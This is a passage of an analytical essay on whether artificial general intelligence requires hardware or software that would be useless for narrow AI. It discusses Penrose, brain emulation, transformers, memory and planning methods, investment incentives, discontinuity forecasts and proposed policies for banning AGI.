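The physicist Roger Penrose has made a claim that, if true, would put AGI beyond every chip described so far. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later work, he argued that human understanding is not computable, meaning that no program could reproduce it on any computer, however fast. He based the argument on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that the rules can't prove. (Rules are consistent if they never lead to a contradiction.) In simplified form, the argument runs:

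1. Suppose a mathematician recognises mathematical truths by following some program, as a computer would.
2. Gödel's method then produces a statement that the program can't prove if it is consistent.
3. The mathematician can nevertheless see that the statement is true.
4. She can therefore do something the program can't, so she wasn't just following the program.

The main reply is that the third step assumes too much. The mathematician knows the statement is true only if she knows the program is consistent. A program equivalent to her whole mathematical ability might be too complicated for her to check, and it might be inconsistent, since mathematicians make mistakes. She can show only that the statement is true *if* the program is consistent, and the program can prove that too. Alan Turing had argued in 1950 that although Gödel's result limits machines, nobody had proved that people are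 free of such limits. Most logicians and philosophers who have written about Penrose's argument reject it.

Penrose thinks the brain relies on physics that nobody has discovered yet. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have suggested that this physics operates in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. If he is right, AGI would need a new type of device that used the same physics. A standard quantum computer wouldn't help, since an ordinary computer can in principle calculate everything a quantum computer can, only more slowly.

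Penrose's view makes this device necessary for AGI if AGI means a machine that understands as people do. If AGI only has to perform as well as people, the device is necessary only if a lack of understanding hurts performance. In mathematics, where one would most expect this, programs on ordinary chips have solved problems that had been open for decades. A defender of Penrose could answer that these programs worked within rules people gave them, and that seeing why new rules are right takes understanding.

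But if the device did improve performance, it would probably have narrow uses. No ordinary program can tell, for every other program, whether it will stop or run forever. If the device helped with even some of the cases that ordinary methods can't solve, software companies would put it in tools for finding bugs. Penrose's claim therefore supports the necessity condition much better than the uselessness condition.

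### Brain scanning

Brain scanning has the opposite problem. In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a human brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, build a computer model of each part, and run the whole model. The resulting AGI would resemble the person mentally. No existing scanner can record a human brain in that much detail. Kokotajlo points out that emulation would also require a detailed understanding of how brain cells work. As of April 2020, researchers had mapped every connection in the nervous system of the tiny worm *C. elegans* but still couldn't simulate its behaviour accurately.

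Computing power may be less of an obstacle. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) summarises an estimate by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that a full emulation of the brain would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second. About 25,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do that. Kurzweil thinks a thousandth of that computing power would be enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does.

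Narrow AI would gain almost nothing directly from the scanner, since a chess program or an advertising system has no use for a copy of somebody's brain. It might benefit indirectly. Convolutional networks, a common type of image-recognition software, took inspiration from 1960s research on the visual cortex, and detailed scans might suggest similar ideas. The scanner would then fail the strict version of the uselessness condition, but hardly any scientific instrument could pass if such indirect benefits count.

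The scanner fails the necessity condition more clearly, because emulation is only one of several proposed routes to AGI. Neither language models nor the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects would need brain scans. Scanning would become necessary only if every other route proved infeasible. Even then, it would be useless only for narrow AI, since doctors could use detailed scans to study brain diseases and neuroscientists could use them to learn how memory works.

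## Software said to be needed only for general intelligence

Today's general-purpose models depend on the transformer, which Google researchers designed for the narrow task of translating sentences. It was therefore useful for narrow AI from the start, so it fails the test. Researchers have named abilities that they think AI still needs to reach AGI, such as learning on the job and remembering things for months, but narrow systems already use some version of most of them. The strongest candidates are methods that let a system choose its own tasks and methods for combining a very large number of abilities in one system.

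### The transformer's start in translation

In early 2017 many of the best translation programs used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. These networks are slow to train because each step has to wait for the one before, and they tend to lose details from early in a long sentence. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) replaced the recurrent network with one that lets every word draw information directly from every other word.

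Suppose the program has to translate "The soup was cold, so Maria sent it back" into German, where the word for "it" depends on the gender of the noun it stands for. The network represents each word as a list of numbers and computes three more lists from it: a query, a key and a value. It then works out what "it" refers to roughly as follows:

1. It multiplies the query for "it" by the key of each word, number by number, and adds up the results. This gives one score per word.
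2. It divides each score by √*d*, where *d* is the length of the lists, to stop long lists from producing extreme scores.
3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax that strongly favours high scores.
4. It averages the values of all the words, using these weights, and the result becomes part of its new description of "it".

With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into tables *Q*, *K* and *V*, the whole calculation is:

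Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

If "soup" scored 3, "Maria" scored 1 and every other word scored far below zero, "soup" would get about 88% of the weight. The network does this eight times in parallel in each layer, so different copies can track different relationships between words. Because it can process all the words of a training sentence at once, it suits GPUs much better than a recurrent network.

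Vaswani and colleagues tested it on two standard translation tasks, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. The model scored 28.4 from English to German, over 2 points better than any earlier system, and 41.8 from English to French. Training the larger version took three and a half days on eight GPUs and about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a third of the compute used for the best earlier English-to-German result.

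Developers of translation software adopted the transformer almost immediately. According to *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), virtually every system in a 2018 news translation competition used one. In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Edunov and colleagues (2018) trained a transformer on 128 GPUs in 85 minutes and raised the German score to 29.3. In 2019 Google began using BERT, another transformer, to interpret about one in ten English searches in the United States. In one of Google's examples, a Brazilian traveller searched for information about visas for the US. The old system ignored the word "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil.

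Developers also trained transformers on far more text, and these became the general-purpose models. If AGI turns out to be a transformer, its most important component will have been useful for narrow AI ever since it was invented.

General methods may have narrow uses less often than this history suggests, though. In 2017 researchers judged most new methods by their scores on narrow tests such as translation. A method that helped only with generality wouldn't have improved any of those scores, so its inventor would probably have dropped it. Researchers now test general-purpose models on hundreds of tasks, so they would be more likely to notice such a method.

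### A list of ten components

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues, has the most explicit list of what AGI needs. The list's ten components come from the psychological theory of human abilities mentioned earlier, and each is worth up to 10 percentage points. For each ability, the last column of the table gives a narrow system that uses at least part of it. That column is not from the paper.

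| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | A narrow use |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | IBM's Watson, answering quiz questions |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Translation programs |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Algebra software |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Programs that prove theorems in logic |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Programs that play games with hidden information |
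| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Recommendation systems |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Search engines |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Driving systems |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Voice search |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Advertising systems |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

Since only 100% counts as AGI, all ten abilities on the list are necessary by definition, but the technologies that provide them may not be. If two laboratories gave their models long-term memory by different methods, neither method would be necessary.

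Burnell and colleagues have a different list of ten faculties, which includes metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking. Metacognition is useful in narrow AI too. On *Jeopardy!*, Watson estimated how likely its answer was to be right and buzzed only when the estimate was high enough. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. If they are right, the argument from single tasks applies to all ten.

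The scores are out of date. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the same table that November. Newer models would almost certainly do better. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests a similar ability by putting a system in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, where it has to work out the goal and how the environment behaves. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both released earlier in 2026. By September, according to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that kept its reasoning between requests.

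Within months, therefore, a commercial product had an ability that leading models had almost completely lacked. But OpenAI sells that product as a general-purpose model, so its success doesn't show that a chess program or a spam filter would gain from the same improvement.

### Learning after deployment

Developers normally stop adjusting a language model's parameters before they release it. A user can still teach it something during a conversation, because the conversation stays in its context window, the text it can process at once. But the parameters don't change, so the next conversation starts without what the user taught it. A continual learner would keep adjusting its parameters as it worked. This is hard to do well, because training on new material tends to damage what a network learned before.

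Hendrycks and colleagues include the lack of continual learning among the barriers to AGI. Steven Byrnes also thinks continual learning is essential, and doubts that further training can turn a language model into a real continual learner.

Recommendation systems already learn continually in a limited way. In 2022 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described a system called Monolith that trains while it serves users. When someone watches or skips a video, Monolith pairs the reaction with the data used to make the recommendation and adds the result to a stream of training examples. One group of machines trains on this stream and, every minute or so, sends the changed embedding rows to the machines that choose videos. A clip that becomes popular can affect people's recommendations a few minutes later.

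This is far from what AGI would need. Monolith uses an enormous number of reactions to improve one kind of prediction, while a new office worker might have to learn an unfamiliar procedure from three corrections by a manager. AGI may therefore need a way to learn from very few examples without forgetting old skills, but this would also be useful for narrow AI. ByteDance would want it because a new user has watched only a few videos, and so would a factory whose inspection system had to recognise a new defect from five photographs.

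### Long-term memory

Long-term memory here includes recalling specific events, such as what a colleague said yesterday or how a draft of a novel ended. A person can learn to type faster without this kind of recall. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues that AGI needs long-term memory to remember earlier problems and avoid repeating its mistakes. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent.

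Developers partly make up for its absence with very long context windows, or by letting a model search a store of documents. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and won't work for tasks that build up days or weeks of material. They suggest a module, such as a LoRA adapter, that keeps adjusting the model's parameters to record its experiences. An adapter leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small correction to them. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters has about 16.8 million numbers. The adapter's correction is the product of two thin tables, for example 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which have 65,536 numbers between them. Training these takes far less memory than retraining the whole table.

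Adapters already have narrow uses. People often train them to make an image generator draw one character or imitate one style. Recommendation systems have a simpler kind of long-term memory. The row of numbers that Meta's system keeps for Anna can reflect advertisements she clicked months ago, although the system couldn't describe those clicks.

Memory of specific events would also be useful in narrow products. A program that teaches only fractions would work better if it remembered which mistakes a pupil made last term and which explanation helped.

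### Transfer between tasks

Transfer usually works in two stages. Engineers train a network on a task with plenty of data, then continue training it on one with less. The network doesn't start the second task from nothing, because it has already learned useful features, such as how to detect edges and textures. Sublime lists adaptability to new tasks as a defining property of AGI.

Narrow systems have relied on transfer for years. In 2017 researchers at Stanford took a network that had learned to classify ordinary photographs and trained it to detect pneumonia and other conditions in chest X-rays. In 2016 transfer between languages let Google's translation system translate between Japanese and Korean without any examples of that pair, after it had trained on Japanese-English and Korean-English sentence pairs.

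These are short steps between similar tasks, whereas an AGI might have to use what it knows about plumbing to understand blood pressure. It isn't clear that long steps like this need a different technology. Language models seem to make some of them simply because their training text covers so many subjects. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that wide knowledge can also help with a single task, such as translation. Someone translating a plumbing manual does better if they have some idea of what a valve does.

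### World models

A world model lets a system predict what will happen next, often given a particular action. The system can use it to try out actions before taking them. Hendrycks and colleagues link Meta's research on world models to one of their tests, in which a system must judge whether the events in a video are physically possible.

GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather program, is a world model for one subject. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours from now, and feeds that prediction back in to forecast further ahead. GraphCast only makes predictions, while MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, also chooses actions. MuZero learned chess, Go, shogi and a set of video games without being given the rules, by building its own model of how each move would affect its later choices and rewards. DeepMind later adapted it to compress YouTube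 videos, where the number of bits used for one frame affects how many remain for the others. It reduced the amount of data by about 4% on average without lowering the quality.

AGI would presumably need a much broader model, covering people and institutions as well as physics. A driving system would gain from much of that breadth. When a ball rolls into the road, a driver who knows that children chase balls will slow down before a child appears. A chess program wouldn't gain anything, but the strict version of the uselessness condition requires that no narrow system gains.

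### Long-range planning

The strategy game StarCraft II is a good test of planning in a narrow system. According to Sublime, an average game takes between 700 and 3,600 actions, compared with 150 to 350 moves for Go. Players act in real time, run an economy and several battles at once, and can't see what their opponent is doing unless they send scouts. Sublime thinks playing the game takes many of the skills AGI would need, including planning, memory, quick responses and creativity.

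DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the basics from 65,000 human games and improved by playing against versions of itself. Some of its opponents were trained only to find and exploit its weaknesses. It beat professional players with strategies they had never seen. But it was clearly narrow. The early version could play only one of the game's three races, on maps it had trained on, and it sometimes behaved erratically when it misjudged whether it was winning.

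A StarCraft game lasts less than an hour and has a clear winner, while a plan to start a company might take years and change completely in that time. But some narrow jobs also last for years. A program that only schedules repairs for a rail network has to decide which bridges can wait, and the consequences of a bad decision may not appear for a decade. Planning software developed for general intelligence would be useful there too if it made better long-range plans.

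### Tomasik and Drexler on building AGI from useful parts

Even if each ability has a narrow use, AGI might need all of them together. Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, rejects the idea that general intelligence works only once a crucial set of components is in place. He reasons that evolution rarely produces a system that is useless until every part is present, so human intelligence probably developed gradually. Engineers could do the same by building partial versions of each component, using people or narrow programs to fill the gaps, and making the parts more general over time.

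Tomasik applies this to the suggestion that an AI might suddenly learn to read well enough to absorb the whole internet. He argues that before a program could read like a ten-year-old, its makers would have had one that read like a six-year-old. They would already have put that one to use, because even a modest improvement can win customers.

The scoring in Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* reflects a similar idea, since it adds up the ten components. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this averaging. Multiplying the scores instead would give GPT-5 zero, because it has no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with 90% overall and no memory would be severely impaired. Still, GPT-5 had many users, which fits Tomasik's view better than the view that a system doesn't work until all its components do.

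The success of these models shows that there is a market for partial AGI, but not that narrow AI benefits from the same technology. Tomasik expected many of the steps towards AGI to be commercially useful, but a company can make money from a better general-purpose model without improving a spam filter. His argument makes it unlikely that AGI needs a technology nobody would pay for before AGI exists, but it doesn't establish that every technology AGI needs is also useful for narrow AI.

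Drexler's proposal comes closer to the stronger conclusion. In what he calls comprehensive AI services, general ability comes from a growing collection of systems that each provide a service, such as translation. One of these services is developing new services. If a dentist needed a program to read a type of X-ray that no existing service could handle, the development service might collect examples, choose a network design, train the network and test it. The collection could eventually cover nearly every task without containing any system that acts like an independent mind. Drexler thinks that broad capabilities are best built by combining focused systems, and that technologies people associate with AGI would be most useful for automating the development of new services.

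If his design is feasible and the whole collection of services counts as AGI, then AGI needs only those services and a way to organise them. The development service is the hardest to classify because it has a single purpose but would need to understand every field it built programs for. Narrow versions of it do exist. Since about 2017, engineers have used programs that search automatically for good network designs, including ones for classifying images.

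Developers haven't followed Drexler's route so far. They have obtained most general capability by training single large models, which now do many tasks that separate services used to do, including translation. This counts against his approach as a forecast but not as a counterexample to necessity, because the necessity condition fails if his route is feasible within the budget and deadline, even if no company chooses it.

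### Ruthenis and Byrnes on a missing algorithm

Thane Ruthenis takes nearly the opposite view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 LessWrong post. He argues that general intelligence is a distinct algorithm, which a system either has or lacks. He compares it to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program if it has enough time and memory. A basic pocket calculator lacks this property, and making it faster wouldn't change that.

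Ruthenis thinks language models work differently. If someone tells a model that a made-up word stands for −1 and asks for 3 plus that word, the model answers 2. He thinks the model is filling in the blanks of a procedure it already has. Language models have an immense number of such procedures, some very abstract, but in his view they can't create new ones after training. A general intelligence could work out how to think about an entirely new kind of problem.

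On this view the algorithm would meet both conditions almost by definition. AGI couldn't exist without it, and any system that used it would no longer be narrow in range. Ruthenis gives the example of a program that could invent new fields of mathematics. It would have to master completely unfamiliar concepts, so it would already have the machinery to learn anything else. A company could still restrict it to mathematics, which would make it narrow by purpose.

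He also explains why nobody would notice the algorithm at first. A weak version inside a large model would have few resources, and the model's existing procedures would usually override it, so its contribution would be "a rounding error". A company that tested it on a narrow product would see no benefit.

The first reader to comment on the post raised two objections. People once thought that logic, planning, strategy games, language and art all depended on some core of general intelligence, but engineers built software that could do each of them without one. The comparison with Turing-completeness may also support the opposite of what Ruthenis argues, because even some very simple sets of rules are Turing-complete. If general intelligence has a similarly low threshold, AI may have crossed it decades ago.

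Later progress has also weakened part of his case. In 2023 he could point out that language models had produced no scientific breakthroughs and that their ideas seemed stale. AGI Society reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model generated the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then translated it into a computer-checkable form and verified it. Ruthenis could reply that solving a known problem is easier than inventing a new field. If that reply fails, either original research doesn't need his algorithm, or developers have already found it while improving commercial models. If they have found it, it might still be useless to a chess program, but companies would already be paying for it.

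Byrnes's missing method, the "simple(ish) core of intelligence" in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), is closer to something one could build and sell. He believes the human brain already uses it. His main evidence is that people learned to farm, write and do physics with the same kind of brain that hunter-gatherers had, without first evolving new genes. Tomasik adds that in blind people, parts of the brain that normally process vision can learn to process sound, as one would expect if visual and auditory areas ran the same basic algorithm.

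Tomasik also gives reasons for doubt. The brain has specialised structures for rewards and fear, and much of what people know comes from thousands of years of culture. A person who grew up alone would not discover general relativity. Even if one algorithm does most of the learning, it may need a lot of specialised help.

If Byrnes's algorithm exists and every feasible AGI needs it, it meets the necessity condition. It has no narrow use today, but that is true of any undiscovered algorithm. The test of uselessness is whether makers of narrow systems would use it if they had it. Since people need far less practice than language models, an algorithm that worked like the brain would probably need much less data. Biology companies, which are short of good data, would want that immediately. Byrnes expects early versions to look unimpressive beside language models, which could delay narrow uses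 and make a discontinuity more likely, but would not make the algorithm useless for narrow AI.

Byrnes's method would be AGI-specific only if its advantage disappeared whenever a system concentrated on one subject. Human learning gives little reason to expect that, since people use the same brain to become good at chess, radiology or translation as to become generally educated.

### Choosing one's own tasks

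Nearly all AI systems work on tasks that people give them. An AGI might instead have to notice what needs doing, decide which problem matters most and drop it when something more urgent comes up.

Researchers have worked on simple versions of this since at least the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed building curiosity into learning programs. In one approach, the program practises whatever it is learning fastest. Suppose its error rate over the last hour fell from 30% to 20% on one task and from 5% to 4% on another, and stayed at 90% on a third. It would practise the first, where its error rate fell most. It has almost mastered the second, and it may never be able to learn the third.

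A method like this could count as an AGI-specific technology because a narrow system already has its task. A chess program that chose to switch to other tasks would be a worse product. Anthony Aguirre's definition of AGI requires a high degree of autonomy, and Ruthenis considers the pursuit of goals inseparable from general intelligence. Under definitions like these, AGI needs some way to choose what to do, which a maker of narrow software might want to leave out.

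But a system with a fixed task still has to choose subtasks. Adam, a robot scientist that British researchers described in 2009, studied which genes produced certain enzymes in yeast. Within this very narrow subject, it formed its own hypotheses, selected experiments to test them, ran the experiments with laboratory equipment and used the results to decide what to try next. Drexler similarly argues that open-ended learning, in which a system explores without a fixed goal, can develop skills useful for limited tasks.

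It is also uncertain whether AGI has to choose its own tasks. *A Definition of AGI* doesn't test for this, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough. If it is, a system could qualify as AGI even if people chose its tasks.

The candidate therefore qualifies only if AGI must be autonomous by definition and choosing between unrelated fields requires a technology that doesn't help in choosing between experiments on yeast. Comparing a medical project with a legal one may well be harder than comparing two genes, because there is no common measure of success, but nobody has shown that it requires a different kind of method.

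### Joining abilities

Tomasik thinks engineers could plausibly reach broad AI by developing many narrow systems and connecting them well. If connecting them requires its own technology, that technology might be AGI-specific, because it would be useful only in combination with the narrow systems.

The argument is strongest when the number of parts is very large. If engineers have to build a separate connection between every two parts, *n* parts need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections. A narrow system with five parts needs 10, which engineers can build by hand. An AGI with 1,000 specialised parts would need 499,500. A method that made these connections automatically could be indispensable to the AGI but save the makers of the narrow system only a few weeks' work. That saving would make it fail the strict version of the uselessness condition, but it could pass the graded version if it was expensive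 enough.

However, many narrow systems combine several methods. Watson used more than a hundred techniques to analyse questions, find possible answers and judge the evidence for them, all to play one quiz game. Tomasik notes that this took about 15 people around four years. IBM would presumably have paid for a tool that automated most of the combining. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search program, and a better way to combine them would have been useful even with only two or three parts.

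AGI may not need so many connections either. If every part can read and write a common format, 1,000 parts need only 1,000 connections, one each. Ordinary language can serve as that format when one program writes a request and another answers it. Another solution is the transformer, which converts text, images and sounds into lists of numbers that a single network can process together. In 2022 DeepMind trained one transformer, Gato, on 604 tasks, including playing video games, describing pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato did many of them worse than a specialised system would have, but combining them didn't require a new kind of architecture.

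General-purpose models have become much better since then, but they may still be poor at using what they know in one field to solve a problem in another. They might need a better way to combine their abilities. If a new method for doing this also helped systems that combine only five abilities, companies such as Tesla could use it for driving. But if it helped only systems that combine hundreds, developers of general-purpose models would be the first to use it, and narrow AI might never need it.

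## What the answer changes in forecasts and in attempts to restrict AGI alone

An AGI-specific technology would have no customers in narrow AI, so its developers would need money from people investing in AGI itself. Whether such a technology exists therefore affects forecasts of when and how suddenly AGI will arrive. It also affects how much a ban on AGI would hold back narrow AI.

### Who pays for what AGI needs

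Suppose a technology would cost $20 billion to develop, and investors think it has a 1% chance of leading to an AGI that earns them $1,000 billion. That chance is worth $10 billion, half the cost, so they don't fund the technology. If it would also earn $15 billion from narrow AI products, the expected return rises to $25 billion and they fund it. If they instead think the chance of AGI is 5%, that chance alone is worth $50 billion, and they would fund the technology without any narrow revenue.

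In general, let *C* be the cost, *N* the narrow revenue and *V* the value of AGI. Investors who care only about the expected return will pay if their estimate *p* of the chance of AGI is high enough:

*p* > (*C* − *N*) / *V*

In the example, *p* has to exceed 2% without narrow revenue but only 0.5% with it. If investors' estimate of *p* started at 0.5% and doubled every three years, they would fund a technology with narrow uses about six years before an AGI-specific one.

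Narrow uses also reduce the loss if the bet fails. Suppose the $20 billion buys equipment that other companies would buy for $12 billion if AGI never came. With a 1% chance of AGI, the expected return is about $22 billion, which is enough to justify the investment. Equipment useful only for AGI would have no such resale value.

This arithmetic mattered more when few investors took AGI seriously. Companies now spend enormous sums openly pursuing it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in a November filing, before its shares went on sale, that it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion was due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss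 on $5bn of short-term compute*. At that rate it would take in $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, described the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

The $20 billion in the example is less than a third of what Anthropic owes for one year. A technology with no narrow use could therefore find a buyer today, and discovering that AGI needed such a technology would be a weaker reason to expect a long delay than in 2015. But most of Anthropic's commitments are for computing that can also serve its current customers. They show that investors will pay for AGI when the same equipment earns money in the meantime. Investors might be much more cautious about a machine that did nothing useful until AGI worked.

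### Purchases as a warning sign

An AGI-specific technology would also make AGI projects easier to spot, because anyone who ordered it would reveal what they were trying to build. But Hyundai's plan to buy tens of thousands of AI chips is weak evidence of an AGI project, since the company can use them for self-driving cars.

A technology that AGI required but narrow AI didn't use would be very helpful to inspectors. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work when checking compliance with a treaty. If 100 companies had large clusters and two were secretly working on AGI, inspectors would have to examine all 100. If AGI needed a special chip, they could start with the chipmaker's list of customers.

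The most plausible AGI-specific technologies are software, which wouldn't give this kind of warning. A method for joining hundreds of abilities needs no factory, and a researcher could carry it on a memory stick. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worry in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a major new algorithm could appear with little notice.

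### Whether AGI would arrive with a jump

An AGI-specific technology might cause a discontinuity, because nobody could sell cruder versions of it first. AI Impacts notes that jumps worth more than ten years of progress are rare, and asks whether AGI is different. Its base rate leaves out measures that start from zero, such as the number of scooters of a given brand. The first scooter was infinitely many years of progress on that measure, but it hardly changed transport.

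Scher and colleagues offer a way to estimate the size of a jump in AI. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed to reach a given capability about threefold a year. The transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress in one step. A jump equal to ten years of progress would have to reduce it by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

Byrnes's missing algorithm could come close to that. By his figures, a brain does at most 6 × 10²² FLOP in its first 20 years, while the largest models of 2026 took an estimated 1.3 × 10²⁷ to train. The ratio is about 22,000, or nine years of progress. The real jump would be larger because people can still do things these models can't. But the first version of the algorithm might be much less efficient than a brain, which would make the jump smaller.

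One argument for a discontinuity is that value can change abruptly even when a technology improves smoothly. A boat that gets slightly better each year may suddenly be able to reach the next island. AI Impacts replies with a hypothetical in which guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second, and today's guns manage only 100. If an ordinary gun were worth $500, the faster one would be worth $50,000, and manufacturers would spend up to almost that much to make each one. Buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so there would be no big jump in value for money.

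The reply has two limits. First, it allows for a large jump in bullet speed, and someone worried about what AGI could do cares more about its abilities than its price. AI Impacts mentions that nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. Second, the reply assumes manufacturers know how to turn money into faster bullets. If AGI depends on a method that nobody knows how to look for, a large prize won't reliably produce steady progress towards it, and companies may spend most of the money on larger versions of what they already have.

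AI Impacts considers this possibility under the heading "one algorithm". If intelligence is simple, researchers might find it in a few steps, each very valuable. Intelligence seems to have evolved fairly quickly, which is some evidence that it is simple. But people have invented many simple things, and few caused large jumps. AI Impacts would change its mind given good reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple for an invention, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

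In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist Robin Hanson gives another reason to expect gradual progress. He points out that most innovation consists of many small improvements, and that a big idea usually needs a lot of small ones before it works well. For example, the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He expects intelligence to work the same way, as a large collection of tools, each useful for some things. He also thought AGI was probably at least a century away, which is much harder to believe now, but his evidence about innovation doesn't depend on that forecast.

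Developers could not sell early versions of an AGI-specific technology for narrow uses, which would remove one cause of gradual progress. Competition between laboratories and the need for many supporting improvements would still favor gradual progress. A sudden jump would be more likely than with an ordinary technology, but there would still be reason to doubt that it would equal ten years or more of ordinary progress, because jumps that large are rare.

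### Hardware overhang

Narrow demand can help create a hardware overhang, since companies could switch chips they bought to rank videos or steer cars over to AGI as soon as the software arrived. The number of copies they could run depends on how much hardware each one needs. Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100 equivalents, gives an idea of the range:

| H100s needed for each copy of AGI | Copies that Colossus 2 could run |
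|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 250,000 | 4 |
| 2.5 million | None |

The first row assumes a requirement of about ten times the computing speed of Byrnes's gaming PC. The last two use the range that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated for matching a human brain. Nobody knows which row is right, and the answer matters far more than the size of any particular site.

Colossus 2 exists mainly for general-purpose models, but chips bought for narrow AI could produce an overhang too. Tesla's AI work is mostly about driving, and its two Cortex clusters have the capacity of at least 230,000 H100s. If each copy of AGI needed 1,000 H100s, Tesla could run 230 copies as soon as it obtained the software.

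An AGI-specific chip would have the opposite effect, the "hardware underhang" that Kokotajlo describes. In that case, AI Impacts expects the first powerful systems to be expensive and rare. An overhang is more likely, since GPUs and TPUs can probably run AGI.

An overhang alone doesn't make AGI sudden, though. AI Impacts compares AGI to a new audio player, which can spread to millions of computers at once but replaces players that were only slightly worse. The chips at Colossus 2 and similar sites already run capable models, so switching them to AGI will have a large effect only if AGI is a large improvement on those models. In that case, the overhang will multiply the effect by the number of copies.

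### Banning AGI by intent

In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, asked how a government could stop research towards AGI without slowing AI in general. He ruled out inspections of large computing clusters as an answer because they would apply to everyone who uses a cluster. He had asked five to ten people, some of whom knew about policy, and none had thought about the question before.

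His own suggestions are about intent. A government could make it illegal to write an AGI, to conspire to write one, or to pay someone whose job description mentions making one. Courts already judge states of mind, as when they decide whether a killing was murder. He also compares AGI research to a company that hires nuclear scientists with the stated aim of blowing up a city. The authorities would presumably close the company before it obtained any uranium. Even a ban that people could evade might slow research, since most researchers want to publish their work and to feel that society approves of it.

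A ban like this doesn't need an AGI-specific technology, because it identifies AGI research by its purpose. Its weakness is that a company can reach AGI through the same work that improves a general-purpose model for its customers. Anthropic's filing shows that companies now state such ambitions openly, but their lawyers would remove these statements as soon as they became evidence of a crime. Benson-Tilsen recognizes part of this problem, since he thinks a ban would have to cover a general scientific assistant even if its makers called it a mere tool.

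In an earlier exchange on the EA Forum, one participant asked how anyone could ban AGI while letting narrow AI continue, and noted that banning large GPU or TPU clusters would not be an option. The other had no good answer beyond sanctions and inspections, and expected it to be hard to tell a very good narrow system from AGI. He hoped companies would lose little by obeying the ban. If an AGI took 100 times as much computing as a narrow system, it would have to be more than 100 times as valuable, so companies might not want one. But a single general-purpose model can now replace many narrow products, and companies have since spent far more on such models than on most narrow ones.

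### Aguirre's caps and tiers

Other proposals would restrict a technology that narrow AI also uses, with a limit meant to be high enough to spare most narrow AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes prohibiting any model that took more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is the full theoretical speed of about 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in training or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second in operation.

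These caps aim mainly at systems far more capable than people. Aguirre concedes that a limit on compute is unlikely to stop AGI unless it is quite low. For AGI he relies on his definition, under which a system must be highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. His rules become stricter with each of these properties:

- A system that is strong in one of them needs no permission for training. AlphaFold, for example, is highly intelligent but not general.
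- A system that is strong in two needs registration before training and an approved safety case, meaning a documented argument that it is safe, before release.
- A system that is strong in all three needs advance approval even for training, and guarantees against major harm before release.

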